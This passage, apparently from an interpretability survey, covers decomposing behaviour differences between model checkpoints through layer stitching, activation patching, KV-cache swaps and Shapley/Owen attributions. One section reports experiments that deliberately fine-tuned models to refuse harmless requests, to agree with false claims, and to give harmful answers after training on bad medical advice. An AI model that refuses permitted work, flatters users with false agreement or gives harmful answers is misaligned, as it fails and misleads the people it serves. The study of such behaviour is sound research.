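Across their experiments, rehearsing a few old images kept the old classes separable in the hidden states, but the network's own accuracy caught up with that separability only when it rehearsed nearly all of them. They attribute this to the hidden states of a few rehearsed images bunching tightly together. Many boundaries then separate the rehearsed images perfectly, but most of them are wrong for the images the network no longer sees.

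Subtracting 26 from 52 counts any damage that a new output layer could repair as readout damage, even if it came from the hidden states. The difference therefore doesn't show that the output layer caused half of the loss.

In a smaller study, *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an image classifier on ten tasks in a row with no rehearsal. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. When they froze the rest of the network and trained a new output layer on the first task's images, accuracy recovered to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original. The new layer's classification problem was easier than the old one's, however, because it didn't have to distinguish the first task's classes from later ones.

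Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of the final readout, but they also found that the main directions of the hidden states had turned by an average of 79 degrees. So the original output layer would probably have failed on the new hidden states too. If so, the change in representation was enough to cause the loss by itself, even though a new readout could repair most of it.

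### When the hidden state moves but keeps the facts

Similarly, the hidden states of the model that stopped writing French might have kept the information but shifted in a direction that lowered the score of every French word. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found this kind of shift in models that forgot facts.

In one experiment, a transformer was trained on invented biographies of two groups of people, with a different set of possible answers, such as cities and employers, for each group. It was then fine-tuned on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though it never saw the first group again. After that, recall slowly declined.

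Early in fine-tuning, every new fact pushes the hidden states toward the same set of answers. The old prompts have a similar form, so their hidden states move too. If each one moves by the same vector $c$, the margin between an old answer and a new one changes by

$$c\cdot(w_{\text{old}}-w_{\text{new}})$$

on every prompt, whatever the fact is. This can be enough to put every old answer behind a new one. A freshly trained probe would notice nothing, because it can cancel a constant shift by adjusting its own constant.

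Palit and colleagues traced the source of the loss of recall in a simplified two-layer model. The output weights for the old answers had barely changed. Undoing the shared part of the change in the first layer, while keeping the fine-tuned output weights, restored recall almost completely. So the facts were available, and the failure to express them was a representation effect.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a public language model. Removing the strongest direction of the fine-tuning change from each weight matrix inside its layers brought back most of the facts that the model had seemed to lose, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The successful edit did not change the fine-tuned output matrix, so recovering the facts did not require restoring the original one.

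Training can erase features as well as shift how a network represents them. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from an image classifier's new hidden states back to its old ones. The map restored many features that had seemed lost, but for most training methods it did not restore all of them, and it tended to recover less as the network learned more tasks.

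For someone who wants to remove information from a model, whether the information is still available can matter more than what caused the output to change. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports tests of methods for making a classifier forget one class of images. After one method, the classifier never recognized the class, but a probe still did 54% of the time. The method also cut accuracy on the other classes to about 28%, so it badly damaged the classifier without removing the information.

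### When to cut here

The output matrix is a good boundary when it has changed a lot, as in early pretraining or after a network has gained new classes. It also suits a developer whose only practical option is to replace the last layer. *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification* (2026) found that forgetting occurred mainly in the output layer and that later tasks could reuse the features from earlier ones. This finding applies to tasks drawn from the same distribution, where the lower layers need to change less.

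Fine-tuning often leaves the output matrix frozen. Then $u_B$ equals $u_A$, and the formula assigns the whole difference to representation, whatever happened in the layers below. Some models also use the output matrix to turn input tokens into their first hidden states. In those models, a change to the matrix affects both $h$ and $u$, and the formula counts the effect through $h$ as representation.

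Even when the matrix changes, most of the interesting differences may lie below it. In Zhou's five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the interaction between earlier and later layers was about 1.7 logits with either model's output matrix. A boundary at the matrix would have counted all of that interaction as part of the representation effect. Trivedi and Melwani's classifier had four blocks of layers. After all ten tasks, probes on the first three blocks did as well on the first task as they had before, or slightly better, while accuracy on the fourth fell from 61.6% to 46.8%. Almost all the damage to the hidden states was in that last block, and only a boundary inside the network could separate it from the three below.

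## Placing the boundary inside the network

Suppose a network has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by one weight, and the final product is the logit margin. The prompt supplies a 1. In checkpoint A both weights are 1, and in checkpoint B they are 2 and 3, so the margins are 1 and 6. With the boundary between the layers, B's representation and A's readout give a margin of 2, and A's representation and B's readout give 3. The decomposition of the gap depends on where we put the boundary:

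| Boundary | Representation effect | Readout effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the first layer** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Between the layers** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **After the second layer** | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The change in the second layer counts as readout at the middle boundary and as representation at the last one. If the boundary is before the first layer, the whole difference counts as readout, because both checkpoints receive the same prompt. Saying that most of a difference lies in the readout therefore means little without saying where the boundary is.

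Real language models can also be cut in more than one direction. Their hidden states form a grid, with a row for every layer and a column for every position in the text. There are three common ways to divide it:

| Boundary | What one checkpoint supplies | What the other computes |
|---|---|---|
| **A layer (model stitching)** | All layers up to the boundary, at every position | All layers above it |
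| **Prompt positions (activation patching)** | The hidden states at chosen positions, after one layer | The other positions at that layer, and everything above |
| **Stored keys and values** | What each layer stored for earlier tokens | Everything for the new tokens |

Zhou's four-way comparisons used a boundary between layers. Patching every position at one layer is equivalent to stitching at that layer, so the two methods are not independent tests.

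### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock used layers and positions to study how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, a question whose correct answer is known. Six base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and their post-trained versions judged 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock measured each judgment as the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options.

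The results are in units of sensitivity, written $d'$. Take one AI text and one human text at random, and let $P$ be the probability that the model leans more toward "KI" on the AI text. Then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A $P$ of 50% gives a $d'$ of 0, 76% gives 1, and 24% gives −1. A negative value means that the model finds human texts more AI-like than AI texts. A general habit of answering "human" has no effect on $d'$, because it shifts the score of every text equally. That was useful here, since in 23 of 36 tests with the plain prompt a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, and accuracy would have shown very little.

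Probes two thirds of the way up the network separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the information the probes found was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style. The models made little use of it in their own answers, many of which were close to chance and some clearly below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B, for example, scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments.

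Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same plain prompt for both versions, $d'$ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change over the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a model that starts at chance, a drop of that size lowers $P$ from 50% to 40.5%. The mean change over three wordings of the prompt was similar, at −0.29, but $d'$ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

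### Cutting between layers

Three of the base models have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. In two of them, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, nearly all of the decline on the textbook summaries occurred during supervised fine-tuning, so Laubrock stitched the base model to the checkpoint from that stage.

The lower layers determined the result, so fine-tuning changed more than the last steps of the computation. The Apertus base model had a $d'$ of 0.43, and the fine-tuned one −0.04. A hybrid of the base model's first eight layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 had a $d'$ of 0.59, and the reverse hybrid had −0.50. Both values fall outside the range of the two real checkpoints, so the sizes of these effects are doubtful, but the direction is clear. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the full decline.

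In the chats, eight base layers again removed the decline in Apertus. Eight fine-tuned layers under a base model were not enough to produce the decline, but 16 were.

In the first eight layers of Apertus, Laubrock also swapped only the attention blocks, which move information between positions, or only the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Restoring the base model's version of either type alone raised the fine-tuned model's $d'$ from −0.04 to just under 0.2, and restoring both raised it to 0.59, so the change wasn't confined to one type of block.

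With the boundary after layer 8, most of the decline on the summaries would count as a representation effect. But the representation there consists of the hidden states at every position, including those of the question, so stitching can't show whether fine-tuning changed how the model encodes the text or what information it gathers from the text at the question's positions.

### Cutting between positions

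To separate these, Laubrock exchanged hidden states at only some positions. The prompt gave an instruction, then the text, then the question and a cue for the answer. The table shows $d'$ on the textbook summaries after an exchange at layer 16, halfway up the network:

| Model that answers | Unchanged | With the other model's states for the text | With the other model's states after the text | The other model itself |
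|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apertus, fine-tuned** | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| **Apertus, base** | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| **OLMo 2, fine-tuned** | −0.50 | little change | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| **OLMo 2, base** | −0.12 | little change | −0.61 | −0.50 |

Exchanging the states of the text transferred essentially none of the difference. Exchanging the states of the question and cue transferred all of it, in both directions and in both models. On the chats, where fine-tuning had improved OLMo 2's answers instead of harming them, the positions after the text again accounted for the change, with most of it coming from the cue and little from the words of the question.

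In Apertus, fine-tuning changed how the lower layers encode the text. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's text states at layers 2 to 12 reduced its $d'$ from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33, a drop equal to 22 to 46% of the difference between the checkpoints. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's text states at layers 4 to 12 restored 30 to 64% of the difference. Replacing the text states at layer 14 or above had no effect, because the positions after the text had already drawn on the answering model's own text states in the layers below. In OLMo 2, replacing the text states had no effect at any of the 12 layers tested.

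The results also depended on the order of the prompt. When the question came before the text, exchanging the text states at layer 16 still transferred only 3 to 22% of the difference. But exchanging the states at the few positions after the text now transferred all of it in only one of four cases, and 42 to 49% in the other three. The states before, within and after the text contributed jointly.

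Results with probes were similar. A probe trained on a base model's text positions worked nearly as well on the post-trained version, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in $d'$ at any depth. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. The small loss at text positions is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the probes for newspaper segments and summaries were already at the maximum score. But the largest loss in any model was still only 0.16 on the chats, where most probes were below the maximum.

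### A repair that changes sides

Post-training also corrected some models' judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus almost always answered "False" to these. A probe trained on statements without a negation was also wrong on the negated ones more often than not, as if it tracked whether the city and country belong together and ignored "not". This may explain the models' errors. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe was right more often than wrong.

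The stitching results for Apertus show how much can depend on the boundary. On 300 pairs of statements, the base model had a $d'$ of −0.87 and the fine-tuned one 4.15, a gap of 5.02. Here is how the gap splits if we use the fine-tuned model's upper layers as the reference:

| Boundary after | Base layers below, fine-tuned above | Representation effect | Readout effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 8** | 4.15 | 0.00 | 5.02 |
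| **Layer 12** | 1.33 | 2.82 | 2.20 |
| **Layer 16** | −0.94 | 5.09 | −0.07 |

The repair is entirely a readout effect if the boundary is at layer 8, and entirely a representation effect if it is at layer 16. Neither description is better, because the relevant weights lie mostly between those two layers.

The result also depends on the reference checkpoint. When the upper layers come from the base model instead, the lower layers account for 2.08 of the gap at layer 8 and all of it at layer 12. Part of this disagreement may arise because $d'$ cannot exceed 4.15 with 300 pairs, so a hybrid could reach the maximum and still be somewhat worse than the fine-tuned model.

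Patching showed that models differed in which positions carried the same repair, and at which layers. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's hidden states for the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair to the base model at layer 12, so the base model's upper layers could evidently use them. By layer 16, the statement's states transferred only 33%, while the states at the positions after it transferred 97%. In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23%, and the states at the positions after it transferred 96% as early as layer 10.

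The usual prompt asked whether the statement was true before presenting it, so the question might have affected how the fine-tuned OLMo 2 encoded the statement. When Laubrock put the statement first, the statement's states still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, regardless of the question that follows. In two Gemma 3 models, the statement's states transferred at most 19% and 45% of the repair to the base model, but these base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two answer words.

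### What a few thousand examples did

The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training improves one judgment and harms another. Laubrock found that the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true and none to judge who wrote a text. This fits the results but doesn't establish a cause, so a separate experiment changed the training data directly.

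Each run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Most also added about 2,000 judgments of German news articles, which differed only in their labels or in the question. The table gives the resulting $d'$, averaged over three runs:

| Added judgments | New news articles | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Short chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
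| **Authorship, correct labels** | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| **Authorship, random labels** | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| **Authorship, formal texts labeled AI** | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| **Topic of the article** | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels made the model much better at judging news and textbook summaries but worse than chance at judging chats. Yet probes were about as accurate as before at identifying who wrote each chat. The features that distinguish AI news from human news seem to indicate the opposite in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model, before any fine-tuning, also got the chats backwards.

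That probe's scores predicted the fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats, with a rank correlation of 0.68 after training on correct labels and 0.04 after training on random ones. Word-frequency classifiers trained on the same news predicted those answers less well. This is good evidence that the labels taught the model to use a signal it already represented. It doesn't explain the original decline, because the run with no added judgments didn't reproduce the effect of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning.

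### Cutting between the prompt and the answer

Swapping the KV cache, which holds the prompt's stored keys and values, puts the boundary between tokens instead of layers. The representation is what the model stored at every layer while processing the prompt, and the readout is how it continues from there, again using every layer.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three chat models of 4 to 8 billion weights on 12 tasks. Some tasks taught conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests. Others taught dispositions, such as agreeing with false claims about geography or giving harmful answers in general after training on bad medical advice. The rest taught capabilities, including extracting records into JSON and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian words.

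On every task, the base and fine-tuned models each answered from the other's cache. The swapped cache covered the whole prompt except its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer so far. Each test used 43 to 150 prompts, with 20 answers per prompt.

If we simplify and say that the fine-tuned model shows a behavior and the base model doesn't, the two swaps have four possible outcomes, which correspond to the parts of the decomposition:

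| Base model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with base cache | Main component | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shows the behavior** | Loses it | Representation | German, refusal, lowercase, most dispositions |
| **Doesn't show it** | Keeps it | Readout | JSON, pronunciation, parsing requests |
| **Shows the behavior** | Keeps it | Negative interaction: either change is enough | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
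| **Doesn't show it** | Loses it | Positive interaction: both are needed | Harmful answers in Qwen, without the last prompt token |

Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the cache, while capabilities mostly depended on the weights that generated the answer. The transfer was often partial. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and answer, and never when it used its own. Writing in lowercase transferred to Qwen2.5 in only about 48% of answers. The Llama result is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the base model already reasoned step by step some of the time.

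Loos and Eberle also extended the swapped part of the cache one token at a time and measured how close the model's predictions were to those of each checkpoint. They found sudden jumps at a few tokens, mostly in the system prompt and the chat template. The last prompt token was especially important for dispositions. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may have stored the behavior there. The user's own words usually added little. This resembles the authorship results, although Laubrock's prompts had no chat template.

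The split between cache and weights also depends on how hard one trains. For German answers in Qwen2.5, Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate and compared LoRA with training all the weights. They swapped everything in the prompt but its last token:

| Training | German from the fine-tuned model with base cache |
|---|---|
| **LoRA, learning rate 0.00001** | None |
| **LoRA, 0.0001** | 64% |
| **LoRA, 0.0002** | 86% |
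| **All weights, 0.00003** | 97% |

In all three LoRA cases, the fine-tuned cache still made the base model answer mostly in German, so higher learning rates moved the behavior from depending only on the cache toward needing either the cache or the readout. After the strongest training of all weights, the fine-tuned cache produced German in only 21% of the base model's answers, and the behavior came mainly from the readout. The fine-tuned models in these tests nearly all answered in German on their own. The training recipe can therefore change the decomposition even when the behavior and the boundary stay the same. JSON extraction, however, didn't transfer through the cache even at a high learning rate.

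### When the change appears only near the output

People often assume that fine-tuning mainly alters the last layers. One speech model seems to fit this assumption well. It could often recognize a child's voice or a frightened tone, but rarely took either into account when answering. An instruction to pay attention to such cues helped. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained the model to predict the same next tokens without the instruction as with it.

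On a safety test, the share of answers that took the relevant cue into account rose from 14.6% to 40.3%. On a separate test of whether the model could perceive such cues, its score barely changed, from 53.07% to 53.04%. Wang and colleagues compared hidden states before and after training using linear CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of states arrange the same inputs in the same way. The score stayed above 0.998 through layer 46, then fell to 0.966 at layer 47 and 0.907 at layer 48, the last layer. They had allowed training to change every layer, so the setup did not restrict the change to the last two.

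They conclude that training mainly adjusted how the model uses what it already represents. This change would count as representation if the boundary were at the output matrix, since it happens in earlier layers, but probably as readout if the boundary were after layer 46.

The conclusion is probable, not certain, because nobody swapped layers between the two versions. A small change in the hidden states can have a large effect if later layers respond strongly to it, and CKA doesn't measure that response. In Apertus, the hidden states for the summaries had a CKA of at least 0.97 between the base and fine-tuned models at every layer, yet exchanging those states in the lower layers transferred a good part of the difference in answers.

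### Larger changes in later layers

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested the general assumption in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each run, Billa took the hidden states at seven depths before and after training, rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible, and measured how much they still differed. Billa then fitted a line to these differences, where a positive slope means more change toward the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs.

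This could be an artifact of how networks learn. The training signal starts at the output and travels backward, so later layers may simply receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each step to satisfy

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|} = 0.001$$

where $W_\ell$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\Delta W_\ell$ for their update. Each layer kept the direction of its update, but all layers now moved by the same proportion.

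The slope stayed clearly positive in 12 of 20 combinations of model and training task, was near zero in three, and was negative in five. Gradient size therefore explains the pattern in some cases but not all. Whether the slope stayed positive depended partly on the architecture. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, where the feed-forward block of each layer receives the output of the attention block, it stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations. In Pythia and CodeGen, where the two blocks work in parallel, it stayed clearly positive in only two of eight.

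Even that distinction did not hold for larger models. With equalized updates and ordinary next-word training, the slope was 0.296 for the smallest OPT model and zero for Pythia-160M. In models about ten times larger, it was 0.099 for OPT and 0.265 for Pythia.

The control may also have caused some of the negative slopes. Some tasks produced almost no training signal in the lower layers, and the rescaling enlarged those tiny updates until they were mostly noise. None of the runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so they provide little direct evidence about how base models become assistants.

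Another reason not to use such a profile to place a boundary is that changes accumulate. The hidden state after layer 10 includes the effects of any changes in layers 1 to 9, so more change near the output doesn't show that the weights there caused the new behavior. In the stitched authorship models, for example, a handful of early layers produced most of the decline.

### Choosing boundaries and reporting them

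Where to place the boundary often depends on a practical question. A company that wants a fine-tuned model to reuse prompts already processed by its base model should swap the stored keys and values. This would work at least partly for most of the capabilities that Loos and Eberle tested, but it could remove a convention or a refusal that fine-tuning had added. Someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning changed how a model encodes a document needs to swap the states at the document's positions, including in the lower layers.

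We cannot determine from a single boundary whether the representation or the readout changed. We should run the four combinations at several depths, report the split at each, and state which checkpoint is the reference. If the split changes sharply between two depths, as it did between layers 8 and 16 for negation in Apertus, we should examine the layers between them.

Testing only two or three depths may not be enough. Laubrock first patched the negated statements only at layers 8 and 16, and the results suggested that the statement's own states had a modest effect in OLMo 2. The 82% at layer 12 appeared only in the later test of 12 layers. That test used 100 pairs of statements instead of 300 because computing time was short. Testing more layers with fewer pairs is reasonable when the location of the change is unknown.

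Some findings depend less on the boundary. The interaction Zhou measured between early and late layers was positive at every boundary tested, though its size varied. We can therefore report its sign as a general result for those models, but any percentage or number of logits should still come with the layer and positions where it was measured.

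## Dividing the difference among more than two causes

Suppose a network has three blocks of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a factor, and the final product is the logit margin. In checkpoint A the factors are 1, 1 and 1, so the margin is 1. In checkpoint B they are 2, 3 and 1.5, so the margin is 9. To divide the gap of 8 among the blocks, we could start with A, swap in B's blocks one at a time, and credit each block with the resulting increase. Block 1 gets a credit of 1 if it is swapped in first, since the margin rises from 1 to 2, but 4.5 if it is swapped in last, since the margin rises from 4.5 to 9.

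This is path dependence: a cause's share can depend on the order in which we make the changes. Three blocks have six possible orders, and the increases add up to 8 in every one:

| Order of the swaps | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 2, 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **1, 3, 2** | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **2, 1, 3** | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **2, 3, 1** | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **3, 1, 2** | 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| **3, 2, 1** | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
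| **Average** | 2.58 | 3.83 | 1.58 |

The order can even change which block looks more important. Block 3 gets three times as much as block 1 in the first row and a ninth as much in the last.

Banks have the same problem when they update their forecasts of loan losses. The loans, the economic scenario and the models have all changed since the previous forecast, and analysts often explain the difference by replacing one input at a time. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, point out that the amounts add up to the whole difference in any order, but the order can materially change the amount attributed to each input.

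Some of the path dependence comes from the scale on which we measure the output. If we took the logarithm of the output, the three blocks would add 0.69, 1.10 and 0.41 in any order, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Taking logarithms rarely helps with checkpoints, since a logit margin can be negative and real blocks do more than multiply.

### Averaging over every order

The averages in the last row are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they earn together. Block 1 goes first in two of the six orders and last in two, and in each of the other two it follows a single block, so its share is

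$$\frac{2(1) + 3 + 1.5 + 2(4.5)}{6} = 2.58$$

For $k$ blocks, let $v(S)$ be the margin when the blocks in the set $S$ come from B and the rest from A. The share of block $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of blocks that leaves out block $i$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the blocks in $S$ come before block $i$. With two causes, the formula reduces to the midpoint split.

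Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain why economists like this method. It is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which for checkpoints amount to the following:

- The shares add up to the whole gap.
- Two blocks get equal shares if swapping either one always has the same effect.
- A block gets nothing if swapping it never changes the output.
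- If the measure is a sum of two others, each block's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

Because of the last condition, a block's share of the change in the logit margin is its share of the change in one token's logit minus its share of the change in the other's. Likewise, its share of the average gap over many prompts is the average of its shares on the individual prompts. Neither equality would hold if we computed shares as percentages of each prompt's gap and then averaged them.

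*Shapley-Value Decompositions of Changes in Wage Distributions* uses the same average to divide changes in wages among three causes: workers' observed traits, the pay for those traits, and workers' unobserved traits.

### Grouping the blocks changes their shares

If we now treat blocks 2 and 3 as a single block with a factor of 4.5, only two orders remain. Block 1 gets 1 in one order and 4.5 in the other, so its Shapley share rises from 2.58 to 2.75, even though the network and the two checkpoints are the same. If the boundary between representation and readout lies after block 1, the representation effect is 2.75 when we treat the readout as one cause and 2.58 when we treat it as two.

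The difference can be much larger. In an earlier example, the readout multiplied a feature by two weights, which were 1 and 1 in A and −1 and −2 in B. If the feature rises from 2 in A to 3 in B, the margin rises from 2 to 6, and the midpoint split attributes 1.5 of that gap of 4 to the feature. If the two readout weights are treated as separate causes, the feature gets only 0.5. Its share falls because the average now includes readouts with one weight from each checkpoint, which neither checkpoint contains. These readouts multiply the feature by −1 or −2, so increasing the feature lowers the margin.

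The Owen value, from 1977, avoids this by fixing each group's total before dividing it among the causes in that group. It averages only over orders that keep the members of a group together. If blocks 2 and 3 form a group, we drop the two orders in which block 1 comes between them. Averaging over the other four gives shares of 2.75 for block 1, 3.75 for block 2 and 1.5 for block 3. The group's total is 5.25, the same as if we had treated the group as a single cause.

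Koh uses the Owen value to explain differences between groups of people. One group of causes contains only the function that turns traits into an expected outcome, and the other contains all the traits. The first stage computes the four combinations of functions and traits and takes the midpoint split. The second stage divides the composition effect among the traits. Let $X_H$ be a person's traits with those in the set $H$ switched from A's values to B's, and let $\bar f$ be the average of the two groups' functions. With $p$ traits, trait $j$ gets

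$$\Gamma_j = \sum_{H \not\ni j}\frac{|H|!\,(p-|H|-1)!}{p!}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\bar f(X_{H\cup\{j\}}) - \bar f(X_H)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over people. These shares add up to the whole composition effect. If the function and the traits were all separate players in one Shapley calculation, the function's share could depend on people with only some traits switched, and might no longer equal the structure effect.

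Koh applied this to body mass index, which averaged 24.91 among British men and 25.44 among American men in a study of gut bacteria. The composition of their bacteria accounted for 19% of the difference, or −0.100. The other 81% came from differences in how the bacteria relate to body mass and from factors missing from the data, such as diet and age. Two kinds of bacteria had shares of 0.076 and −0.065, which nearly cancel in the total even though each is more than half the size of the composition effect.

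The first stage applies directly to checkpoints, with the four averages measured instead of predicted. The second stage is easier for checkpoints than for people. To construct a person with British levels of some bacteria and American levels of others, Koh has to decide which Briton to combine with which American, and pairs them to minimize the average distance between their traits. When two checkpoints run on the same prompts, their hidden states are already paired, because each prompt has one from A and one from B. Matching by distance could do harm by pairing hidden states from different prompts.

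This pairing also satisfies a condition Koh sets for the matching rule. If both checkpoints compute identical hidden states, mixing entries from the two changes nothing. Pairing people independently at random would fail this condition.

Koh's function is a single player, so the structure effect is not divided. A readout with several layers can be divided like the representation, by swapping its layers one at a time and recomputing the layers above. A full Owen decomposition of two checkpoints can therefore assign a share to every layer while keeping the totals from the original four combinations.

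Earlier work had used similar averages for related questions. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) divides the change between two sets of parameters in an economic model among groups of those parameters. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines why an algorithm performs worse on new data, such as a hospital model applied to heart-failure patients. It first separates changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them, then uses Shapley values for individual variables. That paper compares one algorithm's performance on different data, whereas two checkpoints are different networks run on the same data.

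### Moving the weights gradually

Instead of swapping whole blocks, we can move all the weights from A's values to B's in tiny steps, and credit each weight with the effect of its own movement. Let $\theta(t)$ be the weights along some path, with $\theta(0)$ for A and $\theta(1)$ for B. Then the change in a smooth measure $Y$ is

$$Y_B - Y_A = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\,dt$$

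Each term is one weight's share. The total is the same for every path from A to B, but the shares are not.

The simplest path is a straight line, as in the method of integrated gradients. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026) uses one between the weights of two image-restoration models. For the three blocks, the factors along the line are $1+t$, $1+2t$ and $1+0.5t$, so block 1 gets

$$\int_0^1 (1+2t)(1+0.5t)\,dt = 2.58$$

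This equals its Shapley share. The two methods agree whenever the output is multilinear, meaning it is a straight-line function of each cause when the others stay fixed. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives the same condition for a related method that divides a network's output among the paths through it. Real networks are not multilinear in their weights, so the two methods will usually give different answers.

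A straight line has the same weakness as a hybrid, because training may never have produced the networks along it. In the example where the readout weights change sign, the line also attributes only 0.5 of the gap to the feature. Along the first five sixths of the line, the readout is weaker than in either checkpoint.

Dividing the difference along the route that training actually took avoids this problem but changes the question. Suppose block 1's factor rose from 1 to 4 early in training, then the other two blocks changed, and finally block 1's factor fell back to 2. The margin would go from 1 to 4, then to 18, then to 9. The other blocks would get 14. Block 1 would get 3 for the rise and −9 for the fall, a total of −6, even though swapping B's block 1 into A raises the margin whichever checkpoint the other blocks come from. Two training runs with identical starting and final weights could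 therefore give different shares, so a researcher who has only the two checkpoints can't recover the shares.

### Following the route of training

In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used the training route to study how small image classifiers learn. Their method, loss change allocation, multiplies each weight's movement at every training step by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, measured on the whole training set. Because the slope can change during a step, they also measured it partway through, and kept the total error below 1% of the change in loss over the run.

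At a typical step, only 50 to 58% of the weights that affected the loss lowered it. In a ResNet trained on small photographs, the first and last layers raised the loss overall in ten training runs. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved the result significantly, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then lowered the loss by less. So we can't infer from a layer's share what would have happened if that layer had never changed.

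Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extend this approach in two ways. They divide any smooth output, such as a logit, instead of only the loss, and they divide it among training examples as well as weights and steps. Their formula also covers AdamW, a common optimizer whose updates carry over gradients from earlier steps and shrink the weights slightly each time. For a prompt $x$ after $N$ steps, it is

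$$f_N(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{k}\sum_{s=0}^{N-1} g_s(x)\cdot u_s(x_k) - \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} g_s(x)\cdot r_s$$

Here $g_s(x)$ is the output's average slope over step $s$, $u_s(x_k)$ is what training example $k$ contributed to that step, and $r_s$ is the part of the step that shrinks the weights. We can add up the products by layer, by example or by period of training.

The formula is exact, but computing the average slopes requires many points within each step. With 100 points, it reproduced every decision of three small networks. With 10 points, it reproduced 74.8% of the decisions of a transformer trained on addition modulo 113.

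Eichin and colleagues used that transformer to study grokking, the late jump in test accuracy. The output layer had the most influence while the network memorized, followed by the attention and middle layers. In the last phase, the influence of the embeddings, which turn the input numbers into hidden states, rose while that of every other layer fell. The shares suggested that the middle layers had formed a useful representation and the outer layers then adapted to it.

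They tested this by putting the trained attention layer and first middle layer into a network with random weights everywhere else. This network learned to generalize within 200 steps, while the original needed 1,939. Putting the final outer layers into intermediate checkpoints also consistently improved the checkpoints' answers, while other combinations made the answers worse. These swaps are better evidence than the shares alone, since Eichin and colleagues did not design the method to give causal explanations.

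They also applied it to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights and 37 public checkpoints. Until about step 60,000, the feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the reduction in loss. After that, attention blocks and the middle and lower layers had more influence.

However, Eichin and colleagues didn't have the training steps between these checkpoints. They simulated one update at each checkpoint on a batch of similar text and divided its effect. The shares therefore describe how the model was learning at 37 points in training and do not add up to the difference between its first and last checkpoints.

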